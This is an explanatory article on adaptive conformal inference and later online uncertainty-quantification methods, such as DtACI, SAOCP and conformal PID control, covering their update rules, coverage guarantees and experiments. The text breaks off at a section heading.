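# How Isaac Gibbs's adaptive conformal inference shaped later work on online uncertainty quantification

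## How adaptive conformal inference works and what it guarantees

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a model's predictions are when data arrive one at a time and may change over time. Before each outcome arrives, ACI gives a prediction set, a range or collection of values meant to contain that outcome. It then makes the next set slightly wider if this one missed the outcome, or slightly narrower if it contained the outcome. Over the long run, the share of outcomes that fall inside their sets approaches a target chosen by the user, such as 90 per cent, however the data behave.

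Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), an oral presentation at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Gibbs, a statistician, finished a PhD at Stanford under Candès in 2024 and then became a postdoctoral researcher with Ryan Tibshirani at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Gibbs's personal web page.

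### Split conformal prediction

ACI modifies split conformal prediction, an older procedure that puts a prediction set around the output of any fitted model. For example, a model might forecast tomorrow's temperature, with 100 past days that were not used to fit it serving as the calibration set. The procedure gives each of these days a score that measures how badly the actual outcome fits the forecast, such as the absolute error. It then sorts the 100 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 3 degrees, the prediction set for tomorrow is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees.

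We write S(X_t, y) for the score of a candidate outcome y given the features X_t, and Q̂(p) for the smallest number greater than or equal to at least a fraction p of the calibration scores. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the prediction set contains every y with S(X_t, y) ≤ Q̂(1 − α).

This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain why by imagining the calibration points and the new point together in a bag, with their order forgotten. Under exchangeability, the new point is equally likely to be any item in the bag, so its score is equally likely to take any rank. For n calibration points without ties, the chance that the new score falls at or below the cutoff is ⌈n(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which for 100 points and α = 0.1 is 90/101, or about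 0.891. A slightly higher cutoff closes the gap to 0.9. The argument holds for any model, but a poor model has large errors on the calibration set and so gets wide prediction sets.

The argument fails when the order of the data carries information. Scores from five calm years in a stock market do not represent the scores of a crisis, so prediction sets based on them will miss too often. Earlier work handled some of these cases. One method reweights the calibration data to resemble the new data, but the user must know the ratio between the two distributions or estimate it very accurately. Another fixes a single conservative cutoff that is safe against any shift up to a given size. Gibbs and Candès wanted a procedure for data that keep shifting by unknown amounts. They could use feedback that the earlier methods lacked, because each outcome in an online setting shows whether the last prediction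 set contained it.

### The update

Suppose the data have shifted and the cutoff Q̂_t(1 − α) now misses 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. Some other quantile of the same scores, perhaps the 95th percentile, would probably bring the miss rate back to 10 per cent. Gibbs and Candès write α*_t for the level that would do so at time t. Nobody observes α*_t, and it moves with the data. ACI therefore keeps a running estimate of it, α_t, and at each time step does the following:

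1. Compute the cutoff Q̂_t(1 − α_t) and issue the set of all y whose score does not exceed it.
2. Observe the outcome Y_t. Set err_t = 1 if it lies outside the set (a miss) and err_t = 0 if it lies inside (a hit).
3. Update the level: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The method adjusts α_t over time while the target α stays fixed. Lowering α_t raises the quantile and so widens the prediction set. The user chooses the step size γ, a small positive number.

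With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in the original experiments, a miss changes the level by 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.0045 and a hit changes it by 0.005 × 0.1 = +0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level does not drift on average when one outcome in ten is a miss. If the miss rate rises to 20 per cent, the level falls by an average of 0.0005 per step. After 100 steps it has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the procedure uses the 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th.

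ACI updates α_t using only the latest outcome, err_t. Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err_t with a weighted average of all past misses, with weights that shrink by 5 per cent for each step back in time. This made the path of α_t smoother but otherwise very similar, so they kept the simpler rule. They chose the step size γ = 0.005 by eye because it kept the path fairly stable while still letting α_t follow visible shifts. A much smaller step makes ACI behave like the fixed method, and a much larger one makes the prediction sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

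### Why coverage holds in the long run

The proof has two short parts and assumes no probability model for the data. It needs a convention for when α_t falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If α_t is below 0, the cutoff is infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible value. If α_t is above 1, the set is empty.

Under this convention, the level α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves it by less than γ, and it turns back once it leaves the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the next set contains everything, which guarantees a hit and raises the level, while if it rises above 1, the next set is empty, which guarantees a miss and lowers it. With the numbers above, 23 misses in a row would take the level from 0.1 to −0.0035, and the next set would be infinite.

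The updates also telescope, which means that adding them up leaves only the first level and the last:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ Σ(α − err_t), with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

Rearranged, the average of err_t over T steps differs from α by exactly |α_{T+1} − α_1|/(Tγ). The level is confined to a bounded range, so this difference is at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ),

and it shrinks to zero as T grows. The same proof reappears in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), where the word for it is "pathwise": the bound holds for every individual sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary picks.

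For α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T. At T = 1,000 this is 0.181, which is not very informative when the target miss rate is 0.1. At T = 10,000 it is 0.018, so the realised miss rate must lie between about 0.08 and 0.12. The bound is much tighter for excess misses alone. Misses push the level down, and from 0.1 it can fall by at most 0.105, to −γ, so the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. Only the opposite error, a shortfall of misses because sets are too wide for a long time, can reach 181. At T = 1,000 the miss rate is therefore at most 0.121, which is already a useful bound for a user who mainly fears undercoverage.

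Gibbs and Candès argue that no proof could improve much on the general bound without some assumption about the starting level. They consider a simple case in which the ideal level is a constant α* and the miss rate is a piecewise linear function of the level. Without random noise, the gap between α_t and α* shrinks by the same factor at every step, and the average coverage error over T steps is |α_1 − α*|(1 − (1 − cγ)^T)/(Tγ), where c is the slope of that function. This has the same 1/(Tγ) form as that bound. With γ = 0.005 and c = 1, the gap halves about every 138 steps, so a badly chosen starting level affects coverage for several hundred steps.

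ACI's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, as Barber and Tibshirani point out, because it concerns an average over the data stream. Split conformal prediction on exchangeable data gives each new outcome a 90 per cent chance of falling inside its prediction set. ACI guarantees the share of outcomes that fall inside their sets over a long period, but not when the misses occur.

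### Gradient descent, and a second form of the update

The update can also be read as gradient descent on the pinball loss, which weighs errors on one side more heavily than errors on the other. After each outcome, let β_t be the largest level whose prediction set would have contained Y_t. A hit means that α_t was at or below β_t, and a miss that it was above. The loss is α(β_t − α_t) after a hit and (1 − α)(α_t − β_t) after a miss, so its slope with respect to α_t is −α after a hit and 1 − α after a miss. A gradient descent step of size γ therefore raises the level by γα after a hit and lowers it by γ(1 − α) after a miss, exactly as ACI does. The expected pinball loss is smallest at the α-quantile of β_t, the level that β_t falls below with probability α, so descending on it moves the miss rate towards α.

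Gibbs and Candès put this derivation in an appendix and mention it only in passing. The standard theory of online gradient descent bounds regret, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Adaptive conformal inference is meant to track a changing level, so the best fixed level is a poor benchmark for it, and they developed their own tools instead. Later papers developed the connection to online gradient descent further.

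It led, among other things, to a version that drops the level and moves the cutoff itself. The prediction set contains every y with S(X_t, y) ≤ q_t, and the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

The sign is reversed because a higher cutoff widens the set, whereas a higher level narrows it. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) describe the level form and this threshold form as gradient descent on the same kind of loss in two spaces. They credit the threshold form to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and say that it generally produces fewer infinite sets and avoids computing a quantile at each step.

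Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) use "ACI" for the threshold form in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, though they note that the original procedure moves the level, so a reader of recent papers has to check which form an author means. The two forms have similar guarantees. For the threshold form, if all scores lie between 0 and B and the cutoff starts in that range, the number of misses differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. With B = 1 and η = 0.005, this bound is 201, compared with 181 for the level form. As before, the bound holds because a cutoff above B always produces a hit and then falls, while a negative cutoff always produces a miss and then rises. Unlike with the level form, the user must know a limit on the scores to compute the bound. η is also in the units of the score, so a sensible value for temperatures may be useless for vote counts.

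Neither form of the procedure settles when the step size η is constant. Gui and colleagues observe that the cutoff moves by at least η min{α, 1 − α} after every observation, so the chance of coverage at each step keeps fluctuating even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Split conformal prediction does settle on such data. If the scores have a continuous distribution, its coverage given the past differs from the target by at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t in expectation, or about 0.017 at the thousandth step.

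### How the best step size depends on the shift

To analyze coverage at a single time, Gibbs and Candès needed an assumption about the data, so they used a hidden Markov model. In this model, an unobserved environment moves between states, each with its own data distribution, and the next state depends only on the present one. They also assumed that the score and the quantile function stay fixed, and that the algorithm has run long enough that its starting level no longer matters. Each state has an ideal level, which would give a miss probability of exactly α in that state.

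Let D be the average size of the change in the ideal level from one step to the next, and let L limit how fast the miss probability can change as the level moves. Then the mean squared gap between the actual miss probability at time t and the target α is at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between α_t and the current ideal level. Each update reduces this distance on average, by more when coverage is further off, while random noise and changes of state add to it. In the long run the reductions and additions must balance, which gives the bound. The term containing D/γ comes from lagging behind the environment and falls as γ grows. The term Lγ/2 comes from jitter in α_t and rises with γ. Their sum is smallest at γ = √(2D), so the best step size grows in proportion to the square root of the environment's shift.

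This guarantee is numerically loose. The value γ = 0.005 is optimal for D = 0.0000125, a very slow drift that adds up to 0.0125 over a thousand steps. Even with drift this slow and L = 1, which corresponds to an ideal quantile function, the bound on the mean squared gap is about 0.005. Its square root is about 0.07, which is large compared with a target miss rate of 0.1. Users also cannot calculate D, because the ideal levels are unobservable. Gibbs and Candès say that the result is not directly applicable in practice, and offer it as support for the intuition that larger shifts need larger steps.

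The same model gives a second bound, on how far the average miss rate strays from its target over a long stretch. ACI's feedback helps keep the average close to the target, because a run of misses widens the sets and makes further misses less likely. If this were the only dependence between misses, the errors would average out at least as fast as independent coin flips. Persistence in the environment works against this, because misses cluster during a long stay in a state where the sets are too narrow. With a well-chosen step size, the bound gets tighter as the shift gets smaller. The distribution-free bound instead gets looser, because a small shift calls for a small step size γ and that bound is of order 1/(Tγ).

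### The two original experiments

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock volatility and on election returns. In both cases the target coverage was 90 per cent, and they compared ACI with a method that was identical except that it held α_t at 0.1. For volatility, they predicted the squared daily return, calculated from opening prices. The forecasts came from a GARCH(1,1) model, a standard tool in economics that computes today's variance from yesterday's variance and squared return. They refitted the model each day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast, and the calibration set was the last 1,250 scores. The fixed method was a reasonable baseline because it also had these rolling updates.

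The authors judged each method by its local coverage, the share of hits within a window of 500 trading days. For comparison, they plotted the same moving average for a sequence of independent coin flips with a 10 per cent chance of a miss. ACI's local coverage stayed within the variation expected from the coin flips. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90 per cent for long periods, and the method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

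Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks. Their main figure shows four that they picked because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so it illustrates how much ACI helps when help is needed, but not how often that happens. They show the other eight in an appendix and report that ACI did well on all 12. This consistency is an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee. Over a window of 500 days with γ = 0.005, the telescoping argument alone allows a coverage error of up to about 0.40.

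The result depended heavily on the score. When Gibbs and Candès reran the experiment with the plain absolute error, without dividing by the forecast, ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90 per cent. A larger γ partly corrected this. Errors are larger in volatile periods, so the quantile of an unnormalised score rises and falls with the market, and ACI has to keep adjusting the level to follow it. Dividing by the forecast removes most of that movement. The long-run coverage guarantee holds for any score, but coverage over a year or two was good only when the score was already close to stable.

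The election experiment imitated a real application, *The Washington Post*'s predictions of county vote totals on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. The newspaper used conformalised quantile regression, a conformal method whose score measures how far an outcome lies outside a band between two estimated quantiles. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones. Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties from data on ethnicity, age, sex, income and education. They sorted the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone. Predictions began after the first 500 counties. At each step the procedure fitted a linear model to a random three quarters of the counties counted so far and calibrated on the rest.

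Local coverage, measured here over 300 counties, dropped sharply for the fixed method whenever the count moved into a new time zone. ACI stayed near 90 per cent, with deviations about as large as those in the coin-flip sequence. The general bound would permit an average error of 0.07 for the some 2,600 predictions in the county sequence, so ACI again did better than its theorem requires. The test is less realistic than its subject suggests, because the order of the counties was reconstructed to include the drift from east to west but not the one from rural to urban. Both experiments also compare the methods on coverage and not on the width of their sets, although a method can raise its coverage by making its sets wider and therefore less informative.

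### What the paper left open

Gibbs and Candès acknowledged several limitations. Their experiments came from only two domains, and their theory for single time steps covered one model of the data and a fixed quantile function, although they constantly re-estimated that function in the experiments. They offered only rough guidance on choosing γ and wanted a way to set it adaptively, without prior knowledge of the shift. They later proposed one in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2024). ACI also requires each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but in many applications outcomes arrive late or in large batches. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) extends both the long-run bound and the hidden Markov result to outcomes that arrive a fixed number of steps late.

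## ACI as a baseline, and methods that tune its step size

Most later papers on online conformal prediction look for better solutions to the problem that Gibbs and Candès posed. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) aims mainly for a long-run miss rate of α without any assumption about the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) defines the task by the same limit on the miss rate. Both papers start from the ACI update, which they treat as gradient descent on the pinball loss. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reruns three simulations that Gibbs and Candès designed for DtACI, their successor to ACI.

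In *AdaptiveConformal*, Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023) released an R package that applies ACI and four of its successors to forecasts from any source, and they mention earlier Python code for several of the same algorithms. They left the original ACI out of their simulations because it was not clear how to set its step size. The two 2026 papers also compare their methods with DtACI rather than plain ACI, so ACI's successors have partly replaced it as the baseline.

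In such comparisons, a new method can look much better or only slightly better than "ACI", depending on which form of ACI was run, and papers use the name differently. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for both the level form and the threshold form, and Susmann and colleagues use it for the whole family. Wu and colleagues call the level form ACI and the threshold form OGD, for online gradient descent. On Amazon share prices, with forecasts from the Prophet model, both forms covered about 90 per cent of outcomes, but their widths differed. The level form had a median width of 47 and an infinite average width, because some of its sets were infinite. The threshold form had a median width of 30 and an average of 55.

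### Why the step size is hard to choose

The long-run bound gets tighter as γ grows, which seems to favour a large step size. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, worked out what this costs in width. They assumed exchangeable scores with a known, smooth and bounded quantile function Q. For small γ, ACI's sets are then wider on average than those of the fixed method by about

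Q″(1 − α) × (γ/2) × α(1 − α).

The extra width comes from fluctuations in the level, so the best step size for such data is zero. Q usually curves upwards near its top end, so a level slightly too low widens the set more than a level slightly too high narrows it. For Gaussian errors, a 90 per cent target and γ = 0.03, the formula gives sets about 1.6 per cent wider.

Autocorrelated errors change which step size works best. Zaffran and colleagues simulated errors in which each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, and tried 100 step sizes γ between 0 and 0.2. When φ was high, some positive γ gave narrower sets than γ = 0. But the best γ rose with φ and then fell, because a steadier set works better when errors are very persistent. A user who knows only that the data are dependent therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower γ, and the best value may change partway through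 the data.

### AgACI: weighting step sizes by their whole record

Zaffran and colleagues' solution, aggregated ACI (AgACI), runs many copies of ACI at once, each with its own step size, and averages their intervals. The copies share one forecasting model and one calibration set, so each extra copy requires only one more quantile calculation. AgACI averages the lower and upper endpoints separately. It scores each copy's endpoints by their pinball loss, at the α/2 quantile for the lower one and the 1 − α/2 quantile for the upper one, and gives more weight to copies with a smaller loss over the whole past. Infinite endpoints cannot be averaged, so AgACI first replaces them with a large finite value.

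A simpler rule was also tested, which uses whichever step size has so far given the narrowest sets with adequate coverage. It covered too few outcomes because a step size chosen this way has often produced sets that were narrow by luck, and its next set is slightly more likely to miss the outcome.

In the main simulation, a random forest predicted a nonlinear function of several inputs plus autocorrelated noise. Each run had 200 initial observations and 100 to predict, with 500 runs at each of five strengths of dependence. AgACI, with 30 copies of ACI, covered at least 89.8 per cent of outcomes at every strength and had the smallest median width among the methods that reached the target. ACI with γ = 0.01 fell below the target when the dependence was strongest. However, the median overstates AgACI's advantage because it does not reflect how often sets are infinite or very wide, and AgACI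 produced such sets more often than some of its rivals. Its advantage was smaller in average width, calculated after replacing each infinite width with a large finite number.

They then predicted French hourly electricity prices for 2019 from the three preceding years. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 gave the narrowest sets with adequate coverage. AgACI's sets covered slightly too much and were slightly wider than these, but narrower than those from ACI with γ = 0. This is a reasonable result, since AgACI was not given a good step size in advance. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) later applied the same version of AgACI to that market.

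AgACI was introduced without a proof of long-run coverage. Susmann and colleagues explain that such a proof is difficult because the method averages the two endpoints separately, so no single sequence of levels describes its sets. It is also unclear how a bound on each endpoint's loss would give a bound on misses. Gibbs and Candès avoided this problem in their comparisons by averaging the levels instead of the endpoints. Liu, Kang and colleagues did the same in 2026, so recent results for "AgACI" may concern this altered version.

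### DtACI: giving recent losses more weight

Gibbs and Candès objected that AgACI gives old and new losses similar importance. If the data drift slowly for years and then jump, the copies with small step sizes have a long good record, and AgACI takes a long time to move away from them. Dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI) also runs k copies of ACI, but discounts the past. At each time step it does the following:

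1. Average the copies' levels, using their current weights, and issue the set for that average.
2. Observe the outcome and find β_t, the largest level whose set would have contained it. Compute the pinball loss of each copy's level.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−ρ × loss), where ρ controls how fast the weights react.
4. Take a small fraction σ of the total weight and divide it equally among all copies.
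5. Update each copy's level by the ACI rule, using that copy's own hit or miss.

The experiments used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. The recommended settings for a 90 per cent target and periods of 500 steps are σ = 0.001 and ρ ≈ 2.76. Suppose two copies hold levels of 0.10 and 0.04 and the outcome has β_t = 0.02. Both copies miss, with losses of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the first copy's weight falls by about 14 per cent relative to the second's. Step 4 keeps every copy's share of the total weight at 1/8,000 or more, so a copy that has done badly for a long time can regain influence soon after conditions change in its favour.

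DtACI has two new parameters in place of γ, but they are easier to set. They depend on the length of the period the user cares about and on the typical size of the loss, which hardly varied in the real data Gibbs and Candès examined.

The main theorem compares DtACI with any moving sequence of levels, over any stretch of the data with a length |I| fixed in advance. Let V be the total distance that the sequence moves during the stretch. With suitable σ and ρ, DtACI's average loss exceeds that of the sequence by at most

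O(√(log|I| / |I|)) + O(√(V / |I|)).

The first term is the error incurred while learning which copy is best. The second is that copy's own error, which again combines lag behind a moving target with jitter around it. The grid of step sizes must be fine enough to contain one that balances lag against jitter. Unlike the 2021 analysis of single time steps, the theorem does not assume a hidden Markov model or a fixed forecasting model.

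The constants in the theorem's bound are large. The theorem requires a largest step size of at least about 1, which makes the second part of the full bound about 0.7 over 500 steps even without drift, while the correct level has an average loss of only 0.045 in that case. The theorem supports the design of DtACI, but its bound is too loose to show much about the method's accuracy over a year or two of daily data.

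DtACI also gives up part of ACI's guarantee. Gibbs and Candès proved that DtACI's long-run miss rate equals α if σ and ρ shrink to zero, but shrinking them would make the method give old data more weight again. They recommend keeping both constant, which can leave the long-run rate slightly off target, though the bias was too small to matter in their examples.

Their simulations show when the discounting helps. In one, the mean of the data alternated between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and third phases, and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the second. AgACI raised its average step size late in the second phase and never lowered it in the third, where its coverage errors were large. DtACI adjusted its step size in both directions. Under slow, steady drift the two methods performed almost identically, and on stationary data AgACI was slightly better.

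Gibbs and Candès repeated the stock-volatility experiment from the original paper. DtACI kept local coverage near 90 per cent for both scores with the same settings, whereas ACI had needed a larger step size for the unnormalised score. DtACI's local coverage errors had nearly the same distribution as those from independent coin flips, which leaves little room for improvement by this measure. AgACI's results were almost the same, except that it reacted slowly to the rise in Fannie Mae's volatility during the financial crisis.

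The second test on real data used weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties, based on earlier case counts and a Facebook survey that asked people whether they knew someone with the disease. Gibbs and Candès ran DtACI separately for each county and showed results for four large urban ones. Coverage stayed close to 90 per cent through several waves of infection with both DtACI and AgACI, while with the fixed method it swung widely in some counties and was consistently off target in others.

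Liu, Kang and colleagues reran the simulations in 2026 and found a similar trade-off. In the setting with jumps, DtACI's coverage in its worst window of 500 steps averaged 86.1 per cent, against 84.8 per cent for AgACI, but its sets were 2 per cent wider. Their own method, which combines many versions of a later extension called conformal PID control, reached 87.3 per cent with sets 8 per cent narrower than DtACI's. On stationary data, DtACI and AgACI had the narrowest sets of the six methods tested.

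### SAOCP: learners with limited lifetimes

DtACI's bound holds for one length of period, which the user has to choose. Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted a bound for all lengths at once. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), combines many learners that each run for a limited time. Every learner is a copy of scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD), which moves the threshold by

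q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α) / √(Σ(err_i − α)²), with the sum running from i = 1 to t.

SF-OGD divides the ordinary threshold update by a quantity that grows with every outcome, so the steps shrink. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, this quantity is about 0.3√t at step t, so a miss at step 10,000 moves the threshold a tenth as far as a miss at step 100. Unlike ACI with a constant step size, SF-OGD settles down on stable data, but it reacts slowly to late changes.

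SAOCP deals with this by starting a new SF-OGD learner at every time step, beginning from the latest threshold. A learner started at time t runs for g × 2ⁿ steps, where 2ⁿ is the largest power of two that divides t. With g = 8, a learner started at an odd time runs for 8 steps, and one started at time 64 runs for 512. At time 1,000, at most 72 learners are running. SAOCP averages their thresholds, giving more weight to learners that have had lower losses than the combined threshold since they started. After an abrupt change, the newest learners have no outdated history and soon get most of the weight.

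For scores between 0 and D, SAOCP's regret on every interval of length k is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)). Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible order. DtACI can match the order √k for one value of k but not for all. The constant 15 again makes the bound too loose to be useful on short intervals. At T = 10,000 and a 90 per cent target, the bound is smaller than the largest possible total loss only for intervals longer than about 2,800 steps.

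The largest test used the 4,227 daily series of the M4 forecasting competition, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The methods predicted the last 120 points of each series with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Bhatnagar and colleagues measured overall coverage and the coverage error in the worst window of 20 consecutive points, so a window with no misses has an error of 0.1. They ran DtACI, under its earlier name FACI, in its original level form and in a threshold form they called FACI-S.

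| Forecaster | Method | Coverage | Median width | Worst-window error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | FACI | 76.7% | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| Prophet | FACI-S | 86.6% | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| Prophet | SF-OGD | 86.2% | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Prophet | SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | 0.172 |
| ARIMA | FACI | 88.6% | 0.101 | 0.259 |
| ARIMA | FACI-S | 89.1% | 0.103 | 0.243 |
| ARIMA | SF-OGD | 89.2% | 0.106 | 0.245 |
| ARIMA | SAOCP | 87.5% | 0.093 | 0.238 |

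With Prophet, SAOCP did far better than FACI, but most of the improvement came from the threshold form. FACI-S, which also uses that form, nearly matched SAOCP's overall coverage and made up about five sixths of the difference between FACI and SAOCP in the worst window. Prophet's average error on these series was about five times that of ARIMA, a classical time-series model. The threshold form probably helped because its cutoffs can move beyond past scores, whereas the level form takes its cutoffs from those scores, which are too small if the forecaster's errors keep growing. With ARIMA, the methods performed much more similarly, and SAOCP's sets were narrower but had lower coverage. In simulations by Susmann and colleagues, SAOCP also slightly undercovered, and the width of its sets fluctuated more than with the other methods.

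The stronger regret bound comes with a weaker guarantee on long-run coverage. The proven bound on SF-OGD's coverage error shrinks at about T^(−1/4), compared with 1/T for ACI. At T = 10,000, these factors are 0.1 and 0.0001, ignoring constants. For SAOCP, Bhatnagar and colleagues proved a coverage bound only for a variant that picks one learner at random, and that bound goes to zero only if the learners' weights change smoothly enough.

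### Using the size of a miss

The methods above choose a better step size or combine several, but each copy still learns only whether the last set missed. Error-quantified conformal inference (ECI), the 2025 method of Wu and colleagues, also uses the distance between the score s_t and the threshold:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η[err_t − α + (s_t − q_t)f′(s_t − q_t)].

Here f is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and f′ is its slope. The extra term is positive after a miss and negative after a hit. In the tested version, its size peaks at about 0.22 when the score and the threshold differ by about 1.5, then fades towards zero at larger distances so that one extreme outcome does not move the threshold too far. The term has the greatest effect after hits. With α = 0.1, a hit lowers the threshold by 0.1η without the term, but by about 0.32η with it when the score is 1.5 below the threshold. ECI therefore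 narrows sets that are much too wide about three times as fast. The distance is in the units of the score, so the term matters much less for data scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

On Amazon share prices with Prophet, ECI covered 90.1 per cent of outcomes with a median width of 35, compared with 47 for ACI in its level form. ECI's average width was 47, compared with 55 for the threshold form. With a simple autoregressive model, ECI's median width was only slightly smaller than ACI's, at 12.7 compared with 13.8. On synthetic data with two abrupt changes, ECI's median width was no smaller than ACI's. ECI also scaled its step size to the recent range of the scores, which the plain threshold form did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra term.

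ECI's coverage theory is weaker than ACI's. One theorem guarantees at most one miss in any ten consecutive steps for α = 0.1, but only with a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score. With a step size that large, a single miss would make the sets uselessly wide. Another theorem allows ordinary step sizes, but its bound has a term that does not shrink as T grows. In the experiments, ECI's coverage was still within about half a percentage point of the target.

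### Removing the step size

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona eliminate the step size altogether. Their method, UP-OCP, treats the choice of a threshold as a betting problem and solves it with a universal portfolio, an algorithm that invests almost as well as the best fixed split of money between two assets. It keeps two quantities: an estimate of the miss rate, λ_t = (past misses + ½)/t, and a notional wealth W, which starts at 1. The threshold is

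q_t = W(λ_t − α) / (α(1 − α)).

A miss multiplies W by λ_t/α, and a hit multiplies it by (1 − λ_t)/(1 − α). If misses are too frequent, both λ_t and W rise, and the threshold can grow exponentially until it reaches the scale of the scores, so the user does not need to know that scale. But the early sets can be erratic. With α = 0.1, the first threshold is 4.4 whatever the units of the data, and after four hits in a row the fifth set contains only the forecast.

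UP-OCP's proven bound on coverage error shrinks at a rate of about √(log T / T), slower than ACI's 1/T but faster than SF-OGD's. For α = 0.1 and scores of at most 1, the bound is 0.055 at T = 1,000, compared with 0.181 for ACI with γ = 0.005. The two bounds are about equal at T = 10,000, and ACI's is smaller after that. UP-OCP's bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the scores, and it still goes to zero if the scores grow as any fixed power of time.

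The UP-OCP experiments did not include plain ACI. On American Express share prices with a 95 per cent target, UP-OCP was compared with DtACI in its level form and with other methods. DtACI covered 95.6 per cent of outcomes, but at least a tenth of its sets were infinite. UP-OCP covered 93.2 per cent with an average width of 14.8. SF-OGD, with a step size chosen after the fact for best performance, covered 94.8 per cent with an average width of 16.4. UP-OCP's sets were narrower partly because its coverage was lower. But when the target varied from 75 to 95 per cent, UP-OCP had the smallest average width at any given level of actual coverage. That comparison left out DtACI because its average width was infinite throughout. DtACI's threshold form might have avoided this problem.

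## Conformal PID control, forecasts several steps ahead, and use on deployed models

The methods described so far change a prediction set only after earlier sets have hit or missed. But many forecasting errors follow a pattern. A model of electricity demand may be less accurate every evening, for example, and a method that detected this pattern could widen the evening sets in advance. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) bases such a method on the PID controller, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as room temperature at a set value. A PID controller responds to the latest error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the direction in which the error is moving (derivative). Conformal PID control adjusts the threshold q_t in the same way to hold the miss rate at α.

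### How the controller works

The proportional part is the threshold form of the ACI update, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call quantile tracking. They usually set its step size η to a tenth of the largest recent score, so that it scales with the units of the data. If q_1 = 0 and η is constant, adding up the updates gives q_{t+1} = η Σ(err_i − α). The threshold is therefore proportional to the number of misses so far minus αt.

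The integral part replaces this straight-line relation with a curve, r_t. The authors use

r_t(x) = K tan(x log t / (tC)),

where x is the excess of misses, K puts the result on the scale of the scores and C controls how soon the curve steepens. Once the quantity inside the tangent reaches π/2, they set the output to infinity. With C = 1, an excess of 20 misses at step 1,000 adds only 0.14K to the threshold, while an excess of 200 adds 5.2K.

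For the derivative part, a second model called a scorecaster forecasts the relevant quantile of the next score. It can use anything known at the time, including data that the original forecaster ignored. The full update is

q_{t+1} = g_t + η(err_t − α) + r_t(Σ(err_i − α)), with the sum running from i = 1 to t,

where g_t is the scorecaster's forecast. Setting g_t = q_t removes the scorecaster and leaves quantile tracking plus the integral part.

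Long-run coverage holds for any bounded scorecaster, however inaccurate. The threshold is q̂, the sum of the first two terms, plus the output of r_t. A miss occurs when the score exceeds this threshold, or equivalently when the score minus q̂ exceeds the output of r_t. If the scores and q̂ all lie between −b/2 and b/2, that difference is at most b. The proof requires r_t to reach b once the excess of misses passes c·h(t), where c is a constant and h(t) grows more slowly than t. The next outcome is then certain to be a hit, which reduces the excess. The same argument works in reverse when there are too few misses, so the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most (c·h(T) + 1)/T.

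With the tangent function, this guarantee is weak over realistic periods. The function corresponds to h(t) = t/log t, so the bound shrinks only at the rate 1/log T. With C = 1 and no limit on the scores, the bound is 0.23 at T = 1,000 and 0.17 at T = 10,000. For ACI with γ = 0.005, the bound at T = 10,000 is 0.018.

The proof also allows changes to the other parts. Dupuy, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, made the proportional term depend on how far the outcome lay from the edge of the set. They could still prove long-run coverage as long as the integral term counted actual misses. Changing the integral term in the same way required an extra assumption, which they considered fairly strong.

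### Infinite and empty sets

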